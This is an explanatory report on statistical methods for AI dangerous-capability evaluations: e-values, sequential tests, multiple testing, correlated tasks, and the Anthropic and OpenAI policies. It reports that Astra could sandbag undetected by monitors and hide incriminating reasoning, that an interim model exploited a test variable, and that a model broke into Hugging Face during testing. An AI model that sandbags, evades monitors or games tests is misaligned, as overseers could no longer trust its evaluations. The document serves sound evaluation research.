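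A likelihood ratio also depends heavily on the rate the evaluator bets on. The 1% bet suits a model that succeeds about 1% of the time. If the true rate is above 2.5%, the product tends to shrink, so a model at 3%, though below the threshold, would have only about an even chance of ever being cleared. Betting on 2.5% would help such a model somewhat, but a model with no successes would then need 116 tasks instead of 73. The evaluator could also bet that the model never succeeds. That takes only 59 clean tasks, the same as the fixed test, but a single success permanently reduces the product to zero.

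Fischer and Ramdas describe a way to avoid committing to one rate. The evaluator estimates the rate from the tasks so far and uses that estimate to set the bet on the next task. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on earlier results. This method usually takes more tasks than a good guess made at the start, because the early bets are based on few results.

The likelihood ratio test goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) also has a lower limit, at which the evaluator gives up on clearing the model. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two success rates is the true one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that an SPRT gives the same guarantees as their fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The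 saving is similar in the running example, where clearing a model that never succeeds takes 73 tasks, 41% fewer than the 124 in the third row. But that is 24% more than a 59-task test, so the saving applies to an evaluator who would otherwise have planned a test large enough to tolerate some successes.

Fischer and Ramdas point out that Wald's approximate limits don't guarantee the intended error rate. With alpha at 5% and a 20% allowance for failing to clear a harmless model, the upper limit would be 16 instead of 20, and the guarantee on false clearance would weaken from 5% to 6.25%. An evaluator who wants the full guarantee should keep the limit at 20. *AgentAssay* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent still passes 90% of its trials after a change, uses the approximate limits. It reports that a fixed test would take 109 trials and a sequential one about 52 if the agent is fine and 34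 if its pass rate has fallen to 80%. Wald's usual formula, however, gives about 54 for both sequential cases.

### The link with two-stage designs

Statisticians developed adaptive trials and e-values separately, but Brannath and Fischer show that they are formally equivalent. Take any two-stage design with a conditional error function A, the chance of false clearance that may still be spent in stage two. Let ψ be 1 if the evaluator clears the model in the end and 0 if not. Then

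E1 = A/alpha and E2 = ψ/A

are e-values for the two stages. E1 has an expected value of at most 1 because the average of A is at most alpha. Given the first-stage result, E2 does too, because a dangerous model then passes with probability at most A. Their product is ψ/alpha, which is 20 if the evaluator clears the model and 0 otherwise.

For biology, Fisher's product test gave an A of 0.189 after 60 clean tasks, so E1 is 3.8. If the model passes the second stage, E2 is 5.3 and the product is 20. If it fails, the product is 0 and no later result can raise it.

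Designers of adaptive trials try to use up the whole error allowance, so the final result is all or nothing, whereas users of e-values keep intermediate results usable. A product of 12 is not enough to clear a model, but the evaluator can publish it, and someone else can run more tasks next month and multiply their evidence into it. Brannath and Fischer prove that, with this flexibility, the test uses less than its full allowance if the first-stage evidence can rise above 1/alpha. In the running example the unused part is tiny, because each failed task adds only about 4% and the product can't jump far past 20. Fischer and Ramdas enlarge each step just enough to use up the allowance, which saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the sample in simulations with normally distributed data but less with yes-or-no outcomes.

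The equivalence also works in the other direction. After any number of tasks, alpha times the running product, capped at 1, is a valid conditional error. For biology this is 0.05 × 11.9, or 0.59, so the evaluator could finish with any new test that clears a model at the threshold no more than 59% of the time. Eleven clean tasks are then enough for biology, instead of 13, and 43 are enough for cyber, instead of 53. But the evaluator gives up the chance to continue after a success.

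E-values allow an evaluator to choose alpha after seeing the data. Biology's product of 11.9 would justify clearance at an alpha of 8.4%. The guarantee then holds on average. If each false clearance counts as 1 divided by the alpha chosen, the expected total is at most 1. Brannath and Fischer think this could help when it becomes clear only during a trial how harmful a mistake would be, for example because one of two drugs turns out to have more side effects. A developer could likewise demand stronger evidence on biology after discovering that its filters are less reliable than it thought. But an alpha fixed beforehand is safer for release decisions, because a developer under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to settle for weaker evidence.

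E-values are less useful to a developer that will run only two stages. The usual advice to choose the e-value whose logarithm grows fastest on average assumes that testing could go on indefinitely. Brannath and Fischer caution that other criteria may suit a trial with only a few stages.

### Several capabilities

The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, however the results depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2025) uses this property in closed testing. For each group of capabilities, the evaluator averages its members' e-values and rejects the intersection hypothesis if the average is at least 1/alpha. The closure argument then gives strong control of the familywise error rate.

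If every capability has reached 20, the average for every group is also at least 20, so the evaluator can reject all seven hypotheses and clear all three capabilities without further correction. In the running example, this takes 13 more clean tasks in biology, 53 in cyber and 13 in autonomy, or 79 in all, compared with 169 for Fisher's product test with equal weights and 126 for the conditional error of a planned 120-task test.

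In this example, two differences explain most of the gap between 79 and 169. The likelihood ratio uses the pooled record, whereas Fisher's test works with p-values that can take only a few values, so its actual error rate is less than half the allowed rate. Averaging also avoids the Bonferroni correction for multiple groups. As with the combination rules, however, the evaluator must choose the e-value method and the 1% bet before the first stage.

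When some capabilities fall short, the others have to make up the difference. Hartog and Lei derive a simple rule for this. The evaluator clears capability i if

e_i ≥ 1/alpha + Σ (1/alpha − e_j),

where the sum covers every capability j whose e-value is below 1/alpha. Suppose the evaluator leaves cyber at 2.3 and continues with the other two. The limit for biology and autonomy becomes 20 + 17.7, or 37.7, which the model reaches with 89 clean tasks in each. Even if the cyber result is disastrous, the limit cannot exceed 40, which takes 90. This is a clear advantage over Fisher's test with equal weights, where one more cyber success prevented every clearance.

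The evidence for a group has to come from one moment. An evaluator may stop testing biology when its product reaches 20 and keep that value while cyber testing continues. But if testing continues in both areas, the exact guarantee doesn't hold if the evaluator averages biology's highest value in March with cyber's highest in May. Hartog and Lei show that, for independent capabilities, this averaging raises the error only slightly above 5%. Once the evaluator has properly cleared a capability, the guarantee covers that clearance even if the product later falls, though the successes that caused the fall still matter.

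Hartog and Lei expect the weakness of individual e-values to outweigh the gain from averaging them when the sample size is fixed and good p-values are available. For a model with no successes, testing three capabilities takes 219 tasks with e-values, compared with 211 under Holm's procedure and 177 under Hochberg's. An evaluator who is sure they won't want more data should use Holm's or Hochberg's procedure.

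### Choosing tasks during the test

Even when testing may stop at any time, the evaluator can't choose tasks freely. If an evaluator moved to harder tasks partway through, a dangerous model's chance of success on them could fall below 5%, and the running product would grow when it shouldn't. Bayesian methods don't remove the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes stopping once an estimate of performance is precise enough, arguing that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the reason for stopping. But it also requires a random order of tasks, and warns that choosing them adaptively may undermine the decision to stop. Patra and Jha add that, depending on the prior, Bayesian tests can fail to control false alarms when results are checked repeatedly.

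Evaluators can choose which tasks to run and still keep a guarantee. In *CELEUS* (2026), the evaluator selects more informative examples with higher probability and uses e-processes to estimate a language model's average error. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, use e-processes to decide which settings of an AI system to test next, so that fewer examples need labels. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a different risk, the chance that a deployed system will fail in a way that testers have never seen. Testers keep an upper limit on that chance that is valid at all times, and stop when it falls below a target.

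Expert red-teamers go further and deliberately look for the tasks on which a system does worst, so their results are weak evidence of its average performance. Zhou and colleagues therefore test two other hypotheses. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs, such as 5%, and on which the system scores below a required level. For a dangerous capability, a failure mode would be a type of task on which the model succeeds too often.

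- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that their search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m observations. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

The auditor keeps an e-process for each of the two null hypotheses and stops when either e-process reaches 1/alpha. Both tests can use the full 5%, because the null hypotheses can't both be true. They can both be false, however, when a failure mode exists and the auditor's search misses it. Passing therefore certifies the system as a whole only if the search is "asymptotically consistent", meaning it would eventually concentrate on a failing group if there were one. Even then, Zhou and colleagues prove the result only in the limit, as the budget grows.

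The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated AI system that was weak in chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%. Chemistry accuracy ranged from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest, and the other subjects met the requirement. Each setting had 100 audits of up to 250 questions each. An auditor who used earlier answers to choose the next questions detected the weakness far more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. The fixed plans often passed the flawed system. Those passes correctly described the audits but could easily mislead a reader about the system.

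The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories' accuracy, but it sampled the less accurate ones more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

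Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can sometimes reach a rigorous verdict with as few as 20 observations. In the first experiment, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed about 15 to 25. These were findings of failure, which can come quickly when a system does badly, but a pass takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation m, no valid test can pass a sound system more often than the test's permitted error rate, and their main experiments set m at 40. After that, with a required accuracy of 85%, the auditor would need at least 19 correct answers even with the most favourable bet.

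Clearing a model at a 5% danger threshold takes even longer. Each task the model fails can multiply the evidence by at most 1/0.95, so 20 failed tasks can raise it to at most 2.8, but the evidence must reach 20 to clear the model.

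## The case for judging all the evidence together

The procedures described so far limit the chance that a dangerous model passes by luck. But test results can be misleading for other reasons, and developers prefer to weigh everything they know about a model before deciding. Under OpenAI's framework, test scores inform the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold, but that decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests' methods are.

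### Why a score needs interpreting

The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show why the company wants this latitude. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but its safety training had led it to refuse many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. That 27-point increase is more than four times the standard error for 60 questions, which is about 6 points.

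With refusals counted this way, Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. Without them, Astra exceeded the threshold on one of the two remaining tests. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a viral shell will package, and Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. With 1,100 variants, the sampling error is only about 0.02. But OpenAI had chosen 0.600 provisionally, on expert advice, and Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

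Staff can also read what a model did to find faults that the scores alone would not reveal. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI is now retiring, each problem had one correct answer among five candidates, but the number of correct answers was supposed to be hidden from the model. Some interim versions inferred it from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true".

Finally, evaluators may fail to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and, where necessary, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It still regards any single attempt as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. In its policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 review that found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk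 of a substantial underestimate was low.

### How the policies changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

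Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced much of the old approach. It introduced Risk Reports, which describe what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections exist and how much risk remains. In version 3.4, effective from July, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that the industry provide "a strong argument" that serious harm will not become significantly more likely, but does not promise to follow its industry recommendations on its own.

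The current threshold for automated research is hard to express as a success rate. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Evaluators have no pool of tasks to sample from when testing the second condition. They could test a proxy, but they would have to judge how much a low score on it proved.

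Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide whether a developer's argument is adequate. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports.

OpenAI is also revising its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI said in August that the revision would bring together its safeguards for training and release.

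The new framework does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release. The latest available version of the framework is therefore still the one from April 2025. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first.

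### The Astra decision

Astra's cyber evaluation was a real two-stage decision. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical after it failed in tests to complete an attack on a hardened target by itself.

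In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed a large improvement in Astra. After considering these results and experts' assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this assessment was preliminary and that further evaluations would follow. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

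The announcement mentions strong performance but no score that would automatically have triggered more testing. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to test more.

In the further evaluations, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

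Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Neither announcement gives an error rate for either stage.

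OpenAI recognised the danger without needing an error rate, because a working attack on a hardened browser is direct evidence that a model can produce one. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harmful result is strong evidence of a model's capability if testers can reproduce it. A clean result provides almost no evidence about whether a model could produce a rare harm when tested another way.

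A reassuring result from the second stage would have been much harder to interpret. If Astra had failed all 20 of the new tasks, OpenAI could have ruled out only success rates of about 14% and above, and it had not published a rule for weighing such a result against its earlier suspicion. A stated error rate would have been more useful for the decision to place GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, because that decision did rest on failed attempts.

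### When chance is the smaller error

The best argument for overall judgement is that bias in a test can matter far more than luck. Suppose the evaluator's methods bring out only a fraction f of a model's real success rate. A model at the danger threshold p0 then succeeds on only f × p0 of the tasks in the test, so the evaluator has to show that the observed success rate is below f × p0. With no successes, clearing one capability takes

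n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − f × p0)

tasks. The table uses an error allowance of 5% and a danger threshold of 5%. The last column shows what happens if the evaluator ignores the problem and runs 60 tasks, as in the running example.

| Share of real success rate brought out | Rate to rule out in the test | Clean tasks needed | Chance that a model at the threshold passes 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 | 5% |
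| 50% | 2.5% | 119 | 22% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 239 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 598 | 74% |

Weak elicitation can raise the chance of a false clearance more than failing to correct for testing several capabilities. Suppose a model is at the threshold on all three capabilities and the tests are independent. With full elicitation and no correction, the chance of at least one false clearance is 14.3%. A Bonferroni correction, which requires 80 clean tasks per capability, reduces this to 4.9%. But if the tests elicit only half of the model's real success rate, the chance is 35% even with the correction. A safety team with a limited budget might therefore benefit more from improving its prompts and tools than from refining its statistics.

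The tasks may also be unrepresentative. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the rate of harm in real use unless something links those prompts to real use. When Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so they are weak evidence of what determined attackers would ask.

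Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct because a larger test may not help. Let s be the probability that a dangerous model underperforms on purpose, and suppose that it always passes when it does. Then

P(false clearance) ≤ s + (1 − s) × alpha ≤ alpha + s.

If s is 10% and alpha is 5%, the total can reach 14.5%. Reducing alpha to 1% lowers it only to 10.9%, and extra tasks cannot bring it below 10%. To keep the total at 5% when s is 3%, the evaluator must lower alpha to about 2.1%, which requires 76 clean tasks instead of 59. When s is 5% or more, the evaluator cannot keep the total at 5%. A second stage does not help if the model underperforms there as well.

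Nobody has a good estimate of s. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide underperformance but not that it would do so unprompted.

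A model that recognises a test has more opportunity to underperform. OpenAI names evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limitation of its alignment evaluations of Astra. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, whereas capability evaluations examine what it can do, so this limitation does not provide an estimate of s. It does make it harder to assume that s is zero.

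OpenAI's framework calls for evaluators to use methods that overcome sandbagging, or else a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. Counting refusals as successes is similarly cautious. If the model in the running example had refused two of the 60 biology tasks and failed the rest, counting the refusals as failures would give a p-value of 0.046. Counting them as successes would give 0.42, which is far too high to clear the model.

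### Rare harms need too many trials

A 5% danger threshold may be much too high for some threats. An attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit works might be content with one success in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators would need far larger tests to rule out such low rates.

Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much larger. The calculation compares a model with an elevated harm rate, p, and one with an acceptable rate, r × p. Every clean trial makes the first model less plausible relative to the second. After n clean trials, the odds that the model is the dangerous one have changed by a factor of

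[(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]^n.

If the evaluator wants the odds to fall to a fraction τ of what they were, the number of clean trials must be at least

n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)] ≈ −ln(τ) / [p × (1 − r)].

Kaur usually sets r at 0.5, so that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The number of trials then grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm:

| Aim of the test | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
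|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance that a model with rate p has a clean result below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of danger to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds of danger to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs in that many trials 12% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.01% would do so 81% of the time. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, a result with no harmful outputs cannot even halve the odds of danger for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular chemical, biological or nuclear capability is this rare, because nobody has good measurements. For any that are, Kaur thinks developers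 should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

Expert testing may supply some of the evidence. Suppose an expert campaign would elicit the harm from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark trials would for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also elicit the harm from 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not results from a real campaign.

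Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial must start again without knowledge of the first, using a different expert or a fresh random seed. Expert evidence is therefore powerful but expensive to replicate.

### What judgement leaves unknown

Statisticians can accept all these criticisms and still object to judgement without a stated rule, because it leaves the sampling error in place and unmeasured. Suppose a committee correctly suspects that its tests bring out only half of a model's ability, but clears the model after 20 clean tasks because the experts are reassured. Even though the committee is right about elicitation, a model at the 5% threshold would produce that clean record 60% of the time.

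Outsiders often cannot calculate the sampling error themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on advanced models, Kaur found only one measure for which a developer reported the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. Developers could publish these numbers with very little effort, since they already have them.

Evaluators who rely on judgement can also underestimate a model. In the first seven months of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A fixed rule could have led to the same mistake, but with a written rule, investigators can check afterwards whether chance, weak elicitation or the threshold caused it.

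Evaluators can also measure some of the bias that developers cite as a reason to rely on judgement. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If that model succeeds on 40% of tasks when experts do their best with it, but on only 20% in the routine test, f is about 0.5, which the evaluator can use in the formula above. The estimate will be too optimistic if the new model underperforms in tests and the reference model does not.

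Evaluators can use overall judgement and still keep an error bound, provided that judgement can only make the decision stricter. If a model must pass the statistical test and then satisfy a committee that may refuse clearance for any reason, the chance of false clearance stays within the test's limit. If the committee can also clear models that fail the test, the limit no longer holds. For example, if the test passes 5% of dangerous models and the committee clears 10% of those that fail, the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model rises to 14.5%.

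Judgement can also help to determine how much testing a model needs. Kaur sets the required change in the odds at

τ = 1 / (L × O),

where L is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O is the odds of danger before the test. Suppose a dangerous release would be 100 times as costly as a delay. If the experts begin with even odds, a clean test must cut the odds to a hundredth, which takes 915 trials at a harm rate of 1%. If other evidence has already lowered the odds to one in ten, 458 trials are enough. If it has raised them to ten to one, the test needs 1,372.

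The same method applies to the running example. After 60 clean biology tasks, the running product from the sequential test was 11.9, which means the results were 11.9 times as likely from a model with a 1% success rate as from one at the 5% threshold. An evaluator who started with even odds between those two rates would put the probability of danger at about 8%. One who started at four to one in favor of the 5% rate, because experts had found the model unusually skilled, would put it at 25%. The evaluator should record the starting odds before the test, because experts who have already seen the results may count the same evidence twice.

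## Whether the guarantees survive correlated tests

The p-value of 0.046 for biology and the running product of 11.9 are both calculated by treating each of the 60 failed tasks as separate evidence. This is reasonable if the evaluator draws the tasks at random and the model attempts each one once, but not if the model makes ten attempts at the same task or a second stage repeats part of the first. Errors on different capabilities may also coincide, but this is less of a problem because the guarantees of several procedures hold however often that happens.

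### Between capabilities

If three tests each have a 5% chance of false clearance, the chance that at least one falsely clears a model is between 5% and 15%. It is 5% if the tests always err together, 14.3% if their errors are independent, and 15% if no two ever err together. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) points out that Bonferroni's correction guards against the 15% case, which is often implausible. But when errors are rare, independent tests have nearly the same total chance of error, so an evaluator can use a much looser limit for each test only if the errors tend to coincide.

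| Procedure | Dependence between capabilities that it allows |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm, fixed order, all-must-pass rule | Any |
| Averages of e-values taken at one moment | Any |
| Simes, Hommel, Hochberg | Independence or positive dependence |
| Tests built on a known correlation | Only the correlation the evaluator assumed |

E-values can safely be averaged under any dependence, but not multiplied. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) reserves multiplication for e-values that arrive in sequence, and notes that the dependence is typically unknown when researchers reuse data for several hypotheses. Suppose the same 37 clean tasks count towards both cyber and autonomy. Each e-value is 4.6, and their product of 21 would reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous in both, even though a model at the threshold fails all 37 tasks 15% of the time. Averaging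 the two e-values would give only 4.6. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that, under arbitrary dependence, even averages can fail if the evaluator uses each capability's highest value so far.

Simes's test, and the Hommel and Hochberg procedures based on it, need positive dependence or independence. Sarkar (2008), in *On the Simes inequality and its generalization*, gives a sufficient condition. Let X1, …, Xn be the test results, and let φ be any function that never falls when one of them rises. Then, for every i,

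E[φ(X1, …, Xn) | Xi] must never fall as Xi rises.

Under this condition, a more reassuring result on biology must not make reassuring results on cyber and autonomy less likely. Normally distributed results meet the condition if none of their correlations is negative. If an evaluator draws separate tasks for each capability and keeps the methods fixed, the results are independent and Hochberg's rule is valid. Negative dependence could arise if one team of experts divides a fixed number of hours among the capabilities, because time spent on a promising cyberattack leaves less for biology.

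Negative dependence usually raises the error only slightly. Gou and Tamhane (2018), in *Hochberg Procedure Under Negative Dependence*, studied p-values that are less likely to be small together than independent ones. In their model, the error of Hochberg's rule is at most 5.25% if the model is dangerous in two capabilities and 5.03% if it is dangerous in three. They correct the rule by lowering the limit for a pair from 0.025 to 0.0238, which requires one more clean task, and the limit for three capabilities by even less. In their simulations, with a billion runs for each setting, the error of the unmodified test for three or more hypotheses never exceeded 5%. If the dependence is unrestricted, however, the error of Simes's test for three capabilities can reach 9.2%. An evaluator who is unsure about the dependence can use Holm's procedure, which requires 34 more clean tasks for three capabilities.

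Two-sided tests, which check for a difference in either direction, have a stronger guarantee. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) gives a computer-assisted proof that Simes's test on three normally distributed results keeps the false-positive rate to 5%, whatever their correlations. Researchers could rely on this in an uplift study to test whether a model changes people's performance at all. But clearing a model requires a one-sided test, which the theorem does not cover.

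An evaluator who knows the correlation can use it to loosen the limits, but the gain is small and a wrong guess can push the familywise error rate above 5%. For three normally distributed results with a correlation of 0.5, each test can use a limit of about 2.0% instead of 1.67%, which lowers the number of clean tasks required from 80 to 77. If the results are independent instead, the familywise error rate is about 5.8%. An evaluator who assumed perfect correlation would test each capability at 5%, and the true rate could be 14.3%.

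Resampling methods estimate the dependence between tests from the data. The FDA notes that their power increases with the correlation, but that their assumptions are hard to verify in small samples. In the running example, one success in 180 tasks would give the evaluator almost no information about the correlation.

### Correlation across models

The theorems above concern how a single model's test results would vary if the evaluator drew new tasks and the model tried again, while its true success rates stayed the same. Capabilities often rise together from one model to the next, but that alone doesn't give developers a reason to expect errors in a single model's tests to coincide.

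Suppose half of all models are at the danger threshold in all three areas and the other half have no ability in any of them. The capabilities are then perfectly correlated across models. But if each area's tasks are drawn separately, a dangerous model's luck on the biology tasks doesn't affect its luck on the cyber tasks, and its chance of at least one false clearance is still 14.3%.

Correlation across models affects how the risk is spread across them. In this example, the risk averages 7.1% over all models, but all of it falls on half of them. If each capability were at the threshold in a random half of models, independently of the others, the average would be 7.3%, spread over seven models in eight. Capabilities can be only loosely linked, as OpenAI's ratings of GPT-6.2 Sol showed, but strong control doesn't depend on how closely they are linked.

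Two models may also do badly on the same questions, which helps an evaluator compare them. Under a formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores on the same questions halves the variance of the estimated difference, if both sets of scores vary equally. Such a correlation would have made Anthropic's old comparison of a new model with its predecessor more precise, but it does not make errors on the biology and cyber tests occur together.

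### Repeated attempts and related tasks

Correlation within a single capability is more serious because it makes the p-value wrong. Suppose the evaluator gives the model ten attempts at each of 60 biology tasks. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the last nine attempts at each task add no information. A model that can solve 5% of the tasks in the pool would fail all 600 attempts 4.6% of the time, but the binomial formula, which treats the attempts as independent, gives a p-value of about 4 in 100 trillion.

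The formula would also allow the model up to 20 successes in 600 attempts. With tasks of this kind, a model at the threshold would stay within that limit 42% of the time, because this only requires that two or fewer of the tasks drawn be solvable. Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures cannot correct this, since they assume the p-values are valid.

Tests that may stop at any time fail in the same way. The running product is valid only if the next attempt has at least a 5% chance of success given all earlier results, and a second attempt at a task the model cannot solve has no chance of success. A model at the threshold has a 66% chance of drawing eight unsolvable tasks in a row, and after ten attempts at each, the product would have passed 20.

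Most cases are less extreme. Statisticians measure the similarity of attempts at the same task with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always agree. For n tasks with m attempts each, the observed success rate is about as precise as one from

n × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. The expression in brackets is called the design effect. It arises because each attempt is correlated with the m − 1 others at the same task, and this increases the variance of their average. With 60 tasks, ten attempts each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 600 attempts are worth about 109 independent trials. No number of further attempts at the same tasks could raise that above 120.

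The figure of 109 describes the precision of the observed success rate, so putting it into the p-value formula gives only a rough answer. The evaluator also needs to know ρ, but cannot estimate it from a test with no successes.

Tasks built from one template cause the same problem. If the evaluator writes 12 templates and makes five versions of each, and the model solves either all five versions of a template or none, the test has only 12 independent results. A model at the threshold would solve none of the tasks 54% of the time. To clear a model, the evaluator would need 59 templates. This applies when the evaluator samples whole templates. If the evaluator draws individual tasks at random from a very large pool, the results are independent even when many of the tasks are similar.

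### Clustered standard errors and testing by task

Miller recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. The ordinary standard error measures how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one, assuming independent questions. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

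where N is the number of questions, s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions within each group. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Accounting for correlation between related questions can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for Anthropic models, compared with an ordinary one of 0.44. The test's 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, the same adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

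Other researchers average the results within each group and analyse the averages. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether language models refer distressed users to professional help, rephrased each questionnaire item five times, averaged the results within 42 symptom groups, and based its tests on those averages. This method adapts to whatever correlation there is, because the averages vary less when the results within a group are less correlated. The paper calls the method conservative on the grounds that it treats all the results in a group as perfectly correlated, but the method does not do this. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups to estimate uncertainty, also to account for whatever correlation there is.

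These methods work well with many groups, but clearing a model often depends on a few dozen tasks and very few successes. Suppose the model solves one of the 60 biology tasks on all ten attempts and never solves the others. Its success rate is 1.7%, with a clustered standard error of 1.65 points. The usual normal approximation gives a 95% upper limit of 4.4%, which would clear the model, but the exact limit for one success in 60 tasks is 7.7%. If a model at the threshold solves each task either on every attempt or on none, it would pass the clustered test 19% of the time.

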